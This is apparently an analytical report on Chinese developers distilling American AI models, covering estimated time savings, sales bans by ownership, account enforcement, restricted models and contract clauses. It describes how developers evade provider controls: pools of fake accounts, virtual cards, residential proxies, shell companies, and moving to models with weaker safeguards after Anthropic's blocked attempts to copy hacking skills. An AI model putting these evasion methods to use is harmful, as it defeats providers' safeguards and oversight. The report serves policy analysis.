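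The list price of Alibaba's exchanges is substantial compared with the cost of training a model. DeepSeek quoted $5.6 million for training V3, the model on which it built R1. NSA, CISA and FBI call that figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. At DeepSeek's cost per operation, a training run the size of o1's would cost about $56 million. At list price, Alibaba's exchanges would have cost at least as much as DeepSeek's run and possibly more than a run the size of o1's. Alibaba used older Claude models, and it may have paid much less than the list price, since proxy services run partly on stolen cards and keys.

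MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, according to Epoch AI. Training on American outputs could save them some of those experiments, but if it could replace research altogether, they would have little need to run so many.

### From saved computing to saved months

The best independent estimate of the gain comes from the same Epoch AI analysis, which starts with DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. DeepSeek had no need to hide this distillation because R1 was its own model. The scores are percentages on AIME (a hard high-school math competition), MATH and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

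| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter distilled model scores less than 2 points below the 32-billion-parameter one on MATH, but 13 points below it on GPQA and 17 on AIME. Some skills fit into a small model much more easily than others. Distillation cut the initial training needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, and for a given MATH score a hundredfold or more. Epoch AI distrusts the larger figure because it rests on a single test.

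Broader comparisons give rougher estimates. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Another hint comes from OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which plausibly has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5. Human voters preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time, although the smaller one does worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. From evidence like this, Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation lets a developer come close to frontier abilities with several times less computing power. That would narrow but not close the roughly tenfold gap in computing power between the richest American companies and their Chinese competitors.

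A saving in computing power can be turned into time. Suppose the effective computing power behind the best models (the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it) grows by a factor of g each year. A developer that loses a k-fold saving then falls behind by

12 × log(k) / log(g) months

Assuming for illustration that g is 10, a twofold saving is worth 3.6 months, a threefold saving 5.7 months and a fivefold saving 8.4 months. The same saving is worth less time if growth is faster.

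These figures are more likely too high than too low. They are calculated as if the saving applied to everything a developer does, including reinforcement learning, where copied text helps least. They also leave out the other outputs a developer could train on if it were cut off from American models. It could use its own, as CTGT did, or those of the best Chinese open-weight model, which is only about three months behind on general indexes. A reasonable guess is that American outputs save a leading Chinese developer one to six months, with most of the benefit in coding and agent work, the skills the campaigns targeted.

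### Can a student pass its teacher?

A student model trained only to imitate its teacher tends to perform worse than the teacher. All four Qwen students in the table scored below R1 on every test. A student can outperform its teacher if the developer gives it something the teacher lacked, such as more parameters. In the experiment with the branching teacher, a student with 1.7 billion parameters never matched the teacher, but one with 4 billion outperformed it. The larger student may have had much of that ability before it was trained on the teacher's outputs.

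Developers can also filter a teacher model's outputs. If the teacher solves a programming task half the time, a developer can ask for eight solutions, run the tests and train the student only on the code that passes. A developer can also take different skills from different teachers, and the NSA, CISA and the FBI say that Chinese companies try to do this with each American model's best features. Reinforcement learning can then improve the student beyond what it learned by imitation.

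Lambert writes in Interconnects that Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, and he attributes much of this to good distillation from internal versions of Opus. Anthropic could use Opus without limits, including unreleased versions, which no Chinese developer can do. Lambert thinks Chinese models are unlikely to overtake the American frontier through distillation, but he doesn't rule it out.

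Epoch AI treats distillation mainly as a way to catch up. To lead, a developer has to find new methods faster than its rivals, and companies with more computing power can test more ideas. Catching up still helps, because a developer close behind needs a smaller breakthrough to get ahead.

### How much of China's progress comes from copying?

The timing doesn't fit the "main reason" theory well. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* tracks the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out (values are approximate, read from a chart). It then widened to about 9 by November 2025, during a year when several companies were distilling. The agencies' advisory says the campaigns had begun by late 2024, but not how much earlier. If they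 began around then, most of the narrowing happened before they started.

But earlier copying may have gone unreported. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. SCSP, a think tank that wants the United States to protect its lead from distillation, concedes that test scores can't show how much of Chinese models' gains came from engineering and how much from copying.

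For the article in AsiaOne, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate it and specialists to prepare the data. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers because they can pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it many times.

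In a November 2024 experiment, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans for coordinating programming agents to train a smaller model.

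Most of these projects made a smaller or more specialized model better at a particular job. They are good evidence that Chinese researchers find American outputs useful, but weak evidence about how much those outputs contributed to the flagship models. The government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread AI through industry, but don't call for companies to distill American models.

Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed the American official's view, telling Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Published training recipes are consistent with this, because they include stages of reinforcement learning that American models can help with but can't replace. According to Lambert's summary, Z.ai fine-tuned GLM-5 and then put it through three stages of reinforcement learning, for reasoning,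 agent work and general ability. Moonshot fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 and then used reinforcement learning on coding, vision, reasoning and agent tasks.

*Open models recap*, a podcast from July, offers several other explanations. Lambert had expected the gap to grow as training became more expensive, but it seemed to be shrinking. He suspects that Chinese laboratories get more out of each dollar, though he isn't sure why. One Kimi engineer told him that it helps to be catching up instead of pushing the frontier. Lambert also thinks that Chinese companies' access to chips, through smuggling and data centers abroad, had increased massively in the previous six to nine months. His guest, Florian Brand, described teams of two or three hundred young researchers who concentrate on improving one model. Brand added that these companies have relatively few users to serve, which leaves more of their chips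 free for training, and that they seem to be buying more outside data.

Distillation may still be important, since companies that keep replacing banned accounts must think the outputs are worth the trouble. But the public evidence falls well short of showing that copying is the main cause of China's progress. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, makes a more defensible claim in Just Security, calling distillation "part of the reason" for the rapid progress.

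Distillation could justify action even if it accounts for only a modest share of Chinese capabilities, provided it is easier to remove than the other sources. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide those capabilities into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training tasks, espionage and help from American models. They single out distillation because they think its influence is plausibly significant and comparatively fixable. They are mainly interested in how the gap would change if American companies deliberately slowed down. In that case, Chinese developers could use copying to catch up only to the best model they could access, and would need their own research to go further.

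## Can American companies keep Chinese-controlled customers out?

How much a Chinese developer can gain from copying depends on which American models it can access. American companies can turn away a Chinese-controlled customer that buys in its own name, though not all choose to. They have had much less success keeping out developers that hide their identity. The exception seems to be Anthropic's Mythos models, which the company offers only to selected organizations.

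### From lists of countries to ownership

The oldest restriction is based on location. OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where it supports its API, and customers who use the API or offer it to people anywhere else can lose their accounts. China was not on the list in 2024, but developers there reached the API through proxies and servers abroad, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong*.

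In June 2024, OpenAI told developers in China that it would start blocking their access to its API, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Alibaba and Zhipu promptly invited those developers to switch to their own models. The block took effect on July 9 and covered traffic from every unsupported country, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024).

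Restricting sales by location leaves a gap, because a Chinese company can set up a subsidiary in Singapore and buy from there. Anthropic closed this gap in its written policy on September 4, 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* described the change as the first of its kind by a major American AI company.

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bans organizations that are controlled, through ownership, from a country where Anthropic doesn't sell, wherever they operate. That includes any organization in which companies based in such countries own more than 50%, directly or indirectly. Majority ownership is only one example of control, so Anthropic can also refuse a customer with a smaller Chinese stake if it thinks the stake gives control. The announcement doesn't define control or explain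 how to add up indirect stakes.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rule. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of where they operate or what their staff would prefer. Subsidiaries could also use Claude to build applications that end up serving the military, or distill Claude and use the resulting model to compete with American and allied companies. Only the concern about distillation is specific to companies that train models. The other reasons apply equally to banks and retailers, so the rule excludes many customers who would never have copied Claude.

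### Who the ownership rule catches

Suppose a Beijing company owns 80% of a holding company in Singapore, which in turn owns 60% of a software firm in London. Anthropic clearly bars the Singapore company. Whether the London firm meets the 50% threshold depends on how one counts ownership. Multiplying the stakes gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, just under the threshold. Following control down the chain puts the firm over it, because the Beijing company controls the Singapore company, which controls the London firm. The general ban on control from China probably covers the London firm either way.

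The table applies the rule to this chain and to some other invented customers.

| Customer | Do Chinese companies own over 50%? | Barred? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore holding company, 80% owned by the Beijing company | Yes | Yes |
| London firm, 60% owned by the Singapore holding company | Depends on the counting | Very probably |
| Paris firm, 30% owned by one Chinese company and 25% by another | Yes, if the stakes add up | Probably |
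| Paris firm, 49% owned by a Chinese company | No | Only if the 49% gives control |
| Singapore startup with Chinese founders, 70% owned by American and European funds | No | No, unless someone in China still controls it |
| Singapore startup, 60% owned by a founder living in Shanghai | No, because the founder is a person | Probably, as the founder controls it |

The 49% stake is the hardest case. The Chinese company can win almost any shareholder vote if thousands of small investors hold the rest, but it may control nothing if a single French company holds the other 51%. A Chinese owner could also cut its stake to 49% and keep control through a private agreement, such as a right to appoint most of the directors, and Anthropic wouldn't know without seeing that agreement.

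### One model, two sellers

OpenAI keeps most Chinese companies out, but Microsoft sells them OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI lets it set its own policy on selling GPT models in China.

The difference dates from OpenAI's 2024 block. *OpenAI's China Ban Doesn't Apply to Microsoft's Azure China* (Liu and Osawa) found that Chinese businesses could still get the models by signing up with Azure, and three customers confirmed they had access. Microsoft's Hong Kong office told the South China Morning Post that nothing had changed there and that OpenAI made its own decisions. *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China* (Feng) reported that Microsoft closed the subscriptions of individuals in mainland China some months later, leaving only business customers.

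Ford and Hawkins, in *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models* (2026), reported that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services. Tencent, Meituan and Ant Group are also significant buyers of AI models, and all four companies train their own models. Much of their spending supports expansion outside China.

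Microsoft sets some limits. It sells only to established companies, and it runs OpenAI's models on servers outside mainland China for fear of theft. Software checks whether customers are using the models to build competing products. But Ford and Hawkins found that Microsoft doesn't monitor Chinese customers any more closely than others.

In November, The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reported that ByteDance was in advanced talks with Microsoft to spend about $500 million more, mostly on OpenAI's models. The House Select Committee on the CCP asked Microsoft for a briefing the same day. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, said Microsoft should not sell AI tools to ByteDance at all (*Moolenaar: Microsoft Should Not Sell AI to ByteDance*, 2026).

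ByteDance can buy GPT models from Microsoft, but under Anthropic's rules it can't buy Claude from anyone. Microsoft doesn't sell Anthropic's models in China. The Decoder, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that the ownership rule also covers organizations that use Claude through cloud services, which would include Amazon's and Google's. Even before that rule, Anthropic's (2024) terms for Google's cloud customers limited the use of Claude to countries on Anthropic's list.

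It isn't clear how much copying happens through Azure. OpenAI has complained to Microsoft that Chinese companies are distilling its models, but *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026) points out that The Information did not accuse ByteDance of this. None of the four Azure customers is among the six companies that the NSA, CISA and the FBI named in September. Meituan's researchers did help train a small model on GPT-4o's output, but they may have got that output somewhere other than Azure.

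One argument for selling openly is that the seller knows who the customer is. Microsoft can inspect all of ByteDance's traffic together and can threaten to end a contract that ByteDance values. A developer behind thousands of false accounts has much less to lose. But this advantage matters little if Microsoft doesn't use it to watch ByteDance more closely.

Microsoft's policy also weakens Anthropic's. A developer has to wait only until it can get access to any model good enough to learn from. If Anthropic's ban delays a developer by two months but another company sells it a comparable model immediately, the ban delays only those skills that the developer can't learn from models other than Claude.

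Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills, but Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic then saw Zhipu's employees switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. If only one company tightens its rules, some of the copying will move to its competitors.

### How companies enforce the rules

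A seller can enforce an ownership rule only if it knows who its customers are. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and use of the service, and bar them from reselling access without approval. Anthropic can suspend an account as soon as it reasonably believes the customer is breaking these rules.

Anthropic checks only some customers' documents. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic may ask for them when a customer tries to use certain capabilities or during a routine check. Signs of resale, or of use from an unsupported country, can also prompt a request. Individuals must show a physical government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic bans accounts that fail a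 check prompted by signs of abuse.

That list of documents doesn't include the names of the organization's owners. A registration number sometimes leads to them. Britain's public register, for example, names the people who control most companies, but Delaware's does not. A shell company like the one behind MiniMax's proxy service can supply a genuine name, address and number, so these checks are better at stopping an invented person than a real company with a hidden parent.

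Payments and internet addresses provide other clues. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that the company blocks users whose payment method comes from an unsupported country. Developers get around such checks. Alibaba's first pool of accounts, for example, used virtual payment cards, throwaway email addresses and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections so that it seems to come from a household.

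Traffic volume doesn't always identify a Chinese-controlled account either. The accounts that Moonshot used to relay its customers' requests averaged fewer than six requests a day each, and Xiaomi's averaged about 13. An account that sends six requests a day looks like a casual customer's, although some of these accounts may also have carried other people's traffic.

Companies therefore try to link accounts and ban them together. In one case, Anthropic examined an account that had a randomly generated email address and used American servers. It traced the operator's logins to proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. But even a mass ban may not interrupt a large campaign for long. Alibaba, for example, quickly moved to its second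 pool of accounts.

Bans that don't stop the traffic can still make it more expensive:

extra cost per request = price of a new account ÷ (requests per day × days before the ban)

The table uses an invented price of $20 per account.

| Requests per account per day | Ban after 10 days | Ban after 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.7 cents | 6.7 cents |
| 6 | 33 cents | $3.33 |

For comparison, a request with 10,000 input tokens costs 4 cents at the list price of Claude Opus 5.5. Bans that take ten days add little to the costs of a developer that sends many requests from each account. A developer that sends few requests from each account to avoid detection pays several times more for the accounts than for the text. Identity checks would raise costs further by making accounts harder to create. If they raised the price of an account from $20 to $100, every figure in the table would be five times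 as high. Enforcement can therefore raise a distiller's costs substantially without shutting it out, but only if enforcement is quick or makes new accounts expensive.

People other than distillers also get past the rules. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Models that never go on general sale

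A company can also withhold a model from general release and choose each user itself. Anthropic has done this with Claude Mythos Preview since April 2026 because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release, and it later did the same with Mythos 5. The restrictions may also have prevented copying, though that was not their main purpose. By September, Anthropic had found distillation campaigns by seven Chinese developers against its generally available models, but had seen no attempt against either Mythos model.

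With a short list of approved users, Anthropic can check each one thoroughly, and unfamiliar traffic stands out. If someone had copied Mythos on the scale of the other campaigns, Anthropic would probably have noticed. The lack of known attempts is weaker evidence that the restrictions would stop a determined one, because Chinese developers were getting plenty of useful text from Claude Opus and may not have tried to copy Mythos. Proxy services could also steal an approved organization's API keys, and each organization Anthropic adds to the list creates another possible route to the model.

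The barrier also becomes less useful once similar models go on general sale. In June, about two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards against its use for hacking. The NSA, CISA and the FBI list Fable 5 among the models that Moonshot used. But the safeguards kept part of the barrier in place, since Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's hacking skills.

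But Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview's ability to build software attacks about five months later. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites this as evidence that the United States can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity.

According to Anthropic, Zhipu prepared for the release by turning public records of software flaws into hacking exercises. It then collected answers from another American company's model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mostly to grade them. Zhipu had no known access to Mythos and apparently didn't need it, because it could learn from a competing model that was for sale.

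Five months is within the 4–7 months that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated for the cyber lag in mid-2026, so there is no sign that withholding Mythos slowed Zhipu down. But Zhipu might have matched Mythos sooner if Anthropic had sold access to it.

The earlier invented example suggests why a short restriction may gain little. In it, a developer does 4 units of work a month, and copying could replace 12 of the 24 units required. Suppose the developer spends the first three months on the 12 units it can't copy, and can then copy the rest almost at once if a similar model is on sale. If that model goes on sale after two months, the developer loses no time. If it goes on sale after five months, the developer needs five months instead of three. The developer would finish in six months without copying, so a restriction longer than that adds no further delay.

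On these numbers, the two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 would have gained nothing. Anthropic could hold its next model back longer, but the gain would shrink or disappear if OpenAI or Google began selling a similar one.

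## What does refusing Chinese-linked customers cost?

Anthropic expected its ownership rule to cost a few hundred million dollars, a noticeable share of its revenue in 2025 but a tiny share now. The rule probably costs more today, because the customers it excludes would have grown too. Bans may also push customers toward Chinese suppliers, but the evidence for such indirect losses is much weaker.

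### The direct loss

When Anthropic announced the rule in September 2025, one of its executives said the effect on global revenue would be in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to the Financial Times article *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups* (2025). In an Anthropic statement in February 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei put it at "several hundred million dollars". Neither said what period the figure covered, though they probably meant a year. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a comparable figure, and its loss is harder to judge because Microsoft still sells OpenAI's models to Chinese businesses.

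If the executive meant $100–300 million a year, the loss would have been 2–7% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which was $4.585 billion according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate had reached $80 billion by the end of October 2026, and the same loss would be only 0.1–0.4% of that. A run rate is current revenue projected over a full year, which companies typically calculate by multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12 (Willison 2026).

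That comparison understates the rule's cost. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. If the barred customers' spending had grown at that pace, they would now bring in $0.9–2.7 billion a year, or 1–3% of revenue. That is plausible, since ByteDance alone was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services.

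Business from Chinese customers might have grown more slowly than business from others, because Chinese customers had good domestic models to turn to. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with 15 years' experience at international firms in China, expected Anthropic's ban on China-controlled firms to have a modest immediate commercial effect. He said these firms were already choosing local technology, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025).

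Anthropic also kept some of the revenue it had meant to give up. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, reported that the Financial Times had found Ant and other Chinese companies using Claude despite the ban, through overseas subsidiaries, cloud providers and other workarounds.

When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it estimated that customers who broke its rules had brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). That is $1.7–2.3 billion out of $33.2 billion. The estimate doesn't measure Chinese revenue, because it covers violations of all kinds and the filing doesn't identify the customers. But Anthropic expanded its detection systems in August and September and warned investors that enforcement could slow its growth, so some of the revenue loss from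 the 2025 rule may be starting only now.

Enforcement also costs money, though Anthropic hasn't said how much. It banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 for violations of every kind (Anthropic, 2026). It would have to do much of this work to stop fraud even without an ownership rule. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) notes that a Justice Department rule also restricts sending certain data to partners, suppliers and investors with Chinese connections, so Anthropic may have to review and renegotiate contracts.

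### Where barred customers go

A barred company can evade the ban, buy from another American seller, or switch to a Chinese model. If ByteDance buys GPT models from Microsoft instead of Claude, Anthropic loses revenue but the American industry loses little. If it switches to a Chinese model, a Chinese developer gains money and data.

The Chinese developers Alibaba and Zhipu tried to win these customers when OpenAI tightened its block in 2024. Nobody seems to have published how many companies switched after Anthropic's rule, or how many would return if they could.

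Chinese developers would earn much less from these customers than Anthropic gives up, because their prices are lower. A customer spending $200 million a year on output from Claude Opus 5.5, at $20 per million tokens, would get 10 trillion tokens. The same number would cost $100 million from Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at $10 per million. It would cost about $35 million from DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the $3.48 per million that Gordon (2026) listed in June in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*.

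Most of that money would go toward running the model. A profit margin of 10% would leave $3.5–10 million for research, about as much as the $5.6 million DeepSeek quoted for training V3. That sum would help a small laboratory but wouldn't transform a leading one. The developer may gain more from the customers' requests than from the profit, because it can use them for training.

Companies that build on American models tend to adopt American standards for connecting models to other software, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol. Some people also worry that if enough of these companies leave, a Chinese alternative could take hold, but there is little sign of this so far. Some DeepSeek customers run its models inside Anthropic's Claude Code, which makes it easy for them to switch back to American models. This suggests that customers who stay with Chinese models do so mainly because of price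 or fear of another ban.

### Fear of being cut off

Companies that are still allowed to buy from American suppliers may avoid them if they think they could lose access later. The best test of this so far was a government order, not Anthropic's ownership rule. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the Commerce Department had ordered it to stop offering Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to anyone outside the United States and to foreign nationals inside it. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. It says Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

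Analysts expected lasting damage. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote that "you can't rely on something that could be switched off", according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a think tank, told Axios that export controls always encourage alternative suppliers, and that the fear of losing access is a big advantage for open models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days and advertised it as a model that nobody could withdraw. Z.ai's shares rose more than 30% in one day, Gordon reports, though some of the rise was probably a response to the model itself.

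Anthropic's revenue figures don't show customers leaving in large numbers. Revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, according to Sacra. It had grown 144% the quarter before, but a slowdown after such fast growth has many possible causes.

Foreign customers also have few options outside the US. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Fortune (2026) that they may gradually move to homegrown models, but that Europe has no real alternative of its own. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity, which would keep the business with a US company.

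Even a small loss of confidence would be expensive, however. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). If that share still holds, foreign customers bring in about $27 billion a year at the current run rate. Losing 1% of that would cost about $270 million, roughly what Anthropic first expected to lose from the rule itself.

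The ownership rule should frighten fewer customers than the Commerce Department's order did. A French bank can tell from its list of shareholders that the rule doesn't apply to it, but it can't predict the next government order. Companies with large Chinese minority shareholders have more reason to worry, because a share sale might push their Chinese ownership over the threshold.

### Are bans or prices spreading Chinese models?

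In early June, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a popular aggregator, came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi. Gordon reports that Chinese models have also become popular in many developing countries, where customers like their combination of price and performance.

Bans are unlikely to be the main reason customers are adopting Chinese models. Most customers outside China could buy American models, and most of the week that Gordon describes came before the Commerce Department's order. A million output tokens cost $50 from Claude Fable 5 but only $3.48 from DeepSeek V4 Pro. American developers, who face no ban, have also been adopting Chinese open-weight models.

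The OpenRouter ranking is a better guide to usage than to revenue. At those prices, DeepSeek would have to sell about 14 times as many output tokens as Anthropic to earn the same revenue. The ranking can also change quickly. By mid-August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third and Claude Opus 5 ninth. Sacra notes that OpenAI had been cutting its API prices aggressively, which may explain some of Luna's popularity.

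Anthropic's own accounts also suggest that prices affect its revenue more than bans do. New model prices and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). That one-quarter drop is larger than the loss the executive expected from the ownership rule, probably over a full year.

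American companies' refusal to sell in China has helped Alibaba, Baidu and others build a domestic market, as TRT World reported. But China also bans American chatbots, so lifting the American restrictions wouldn't open the whole market.

### Why the loss may be smaller than it looks

Anthropic is better off without the customers who were using Claude to train rival models, but they account for little of the revenue at stake. The five distillation campaigns for which Anthropic gave counts in September totaled about 190 million exchanges. At list price, and assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, these would have cost $8–95 million. Even the higher figure is less than 6% of what Anthropic earned from all customers who broke its rules in the first nine months of 2026.

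A narrower ban covering only companies that train AI models would spare banks and retailers. But it might not recover much revenue, because large buyers such as ByteDance and Tencent train their own models.

Anthropic can also sell the freed computing capacity to someone else. The news aggregator Particle News reports that demand has strained Anthropic's supply, and Sacra reports that the company used $5 billion of expensive short-term computing in the third quarter. While capacity is that tight, turning away one customer lets Anthropic serve another or rent less short-term computing, so the net loss may be close to zero.

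This reply will weaken if supply catches up with demand. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, much of it for capacity it will receive in future years. If it has idle chips, refusing a customer will cost it nearly the full value of the lost sales, because it will have to pay for the chips anyway.

Security-minded buyers might also prefer a supplier that refuses Chinese-controlled customers, but there is little direct evidence that the rule has won Anthropic any business. Amodei cited it in February as proof that Anthropic defends America's lead in AI, but US officials have since labeled the company a supply-chain risk and the Pentagon has ended contracts with it, in a dispute over other matters. The rule may do more to prevent losses than to attract buyers. According to Zhou, Anthropic told investors that failing, or seeming to fail, to keep foreign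 state actors out could lead to regulatory action and lost business.

### A break-even example

Anthropic gains commercially from a longer lead because it has more time to sell a model before a cheaper Chinese one matches it. The rule pays for itself if that extra time is worth more than the revenue Anthropic gives up:

value of one month = (yearly revenue ÷ 12) × share of revenue lost once a Chinese model catches up

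break-even delay in months = revenue forgone per year ÷ value of one month

The table uses yearly revenue of $80 billion, or about $6.7 billion a month. It assumes that Anthropic releases one major model a year, that it earns the same profit margin on all sales, and that the rule has no indirect costs. With two major releases a year, each break-even delay would be half as long.

| Revenue forgone per year | Catching up costs 1% of revenue | 5% | 10% |
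|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 3 months | 0.6 months | 0.3 months |
| $1 billion | 15 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| $3 billion | 45 months | 9 months | 4.5 months |

Nobody knows how much revenue Anthropic loses when a Chinese model catches up, but the $600 million effect of price cuts and discounts gives a rough idea. That figure, about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue, also reflects competition from OpenAI and Google, and it leaves out customers who left altogether. If Anthropic loses 3.5% of its revenue when a Chinese model catches up, each extra month of lead is worth about $230 million. To offset its cost, the rule would have to delay Chinese developers by a little under a month if it costs $200 million a year, and by more than four months if it costs $1 billion.

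Copying probably saves a leading Chinese developer one to six months in total, and the ban removes only part of that saving because customers can evade it through proxy services. The ban could plausibly be worth the cost Anthropic first expected, but it probably isn't worth it if the barred customers would have grown as fast as the others.

Anthropic's accounts leave out the benefits to others. Other American developers also gain from a longer lead, and defenders get more time to fix software flaws. Suppose the rule costs Anthropic $1 billion a year and adds half a month to the lead. Anthropic would recover about $115 million of that, so for the rule to break even, the benefits to others would have to be worth nearly $900 million a year, or about $1.8 billion for each month of extra lead.

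## What can contract terms against distillation enforce?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. These terms give each company clear grounds to close an account. They could also support a lawsuit, but none of the three appears to have sued anyone over distillation as of early December 2026. A company could probably show wrongdoing by a Chinese developer that hid its identity with false accounts, but collecting meaningful damages would be much harder.

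### What the clauses forbid

In March 2023, OpenAI (2023) barred customers from using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". OpenAI's *Business Terms* later included two exceptions, and its Services Agreement of May 2025 kept them. Customers may use output to train a model that mainly sorts or classifies data, as long as they don't distribute or sell the model, and to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its service. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to terms of service, lists a newer version of the agreement that took effect in January 2026.

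Anthropic forbids customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", without its express approval. An older version of the clause had the same ban but did not yet mention reselling. The ban is broader than OpenAI's because it covers products as well as models. Read literally, it applies to a coding assistant that runs on Claude and competes with Claude Code.

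Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) barred customers from using the services to develop any machine learning models. A year later, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* barred only the development of models that compete with the Gemini API or Google AI Studio. Google has since also forbidden customers to extract or replicate "any component of the Services", which might include hidden reasoning. Users of Google's consumer products may face a wider ban, since ConductAtlas reports that Google's general terms still prohibit using its AI-generated content to develop machine learning models.

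Meta has loosened its rule the most. Its license for Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023, barred developers from using the model's outputs to improve any other language model. Since Llama 3.1, released in 2024, Meta has allowed this, but anyone who distributes the resulting model must put "Llama" at the start of its name.

| Company | Forbidden | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | Developing competing models with outputs | Private classifiers; fine-tuning OpenAI's own models |
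| Anthropic | Building competing products, training competing models, reselling | Whatever Anthropic expressly approves |
| Google (Gemini API) | Developing competing models; replicating any component | No exception in the clause |
| Meta (Llama 3.1) | Distributing a model trained on outputs without "Llama" in front of its name | Training other models |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make no general exception for research or small models, and their clauses don't define how similar two models must be to count as competitors. In Lambert's PDF example, the small text-cleaning model may not compete with anything OpenAI sells, but the language model trained on the cleaned text might.

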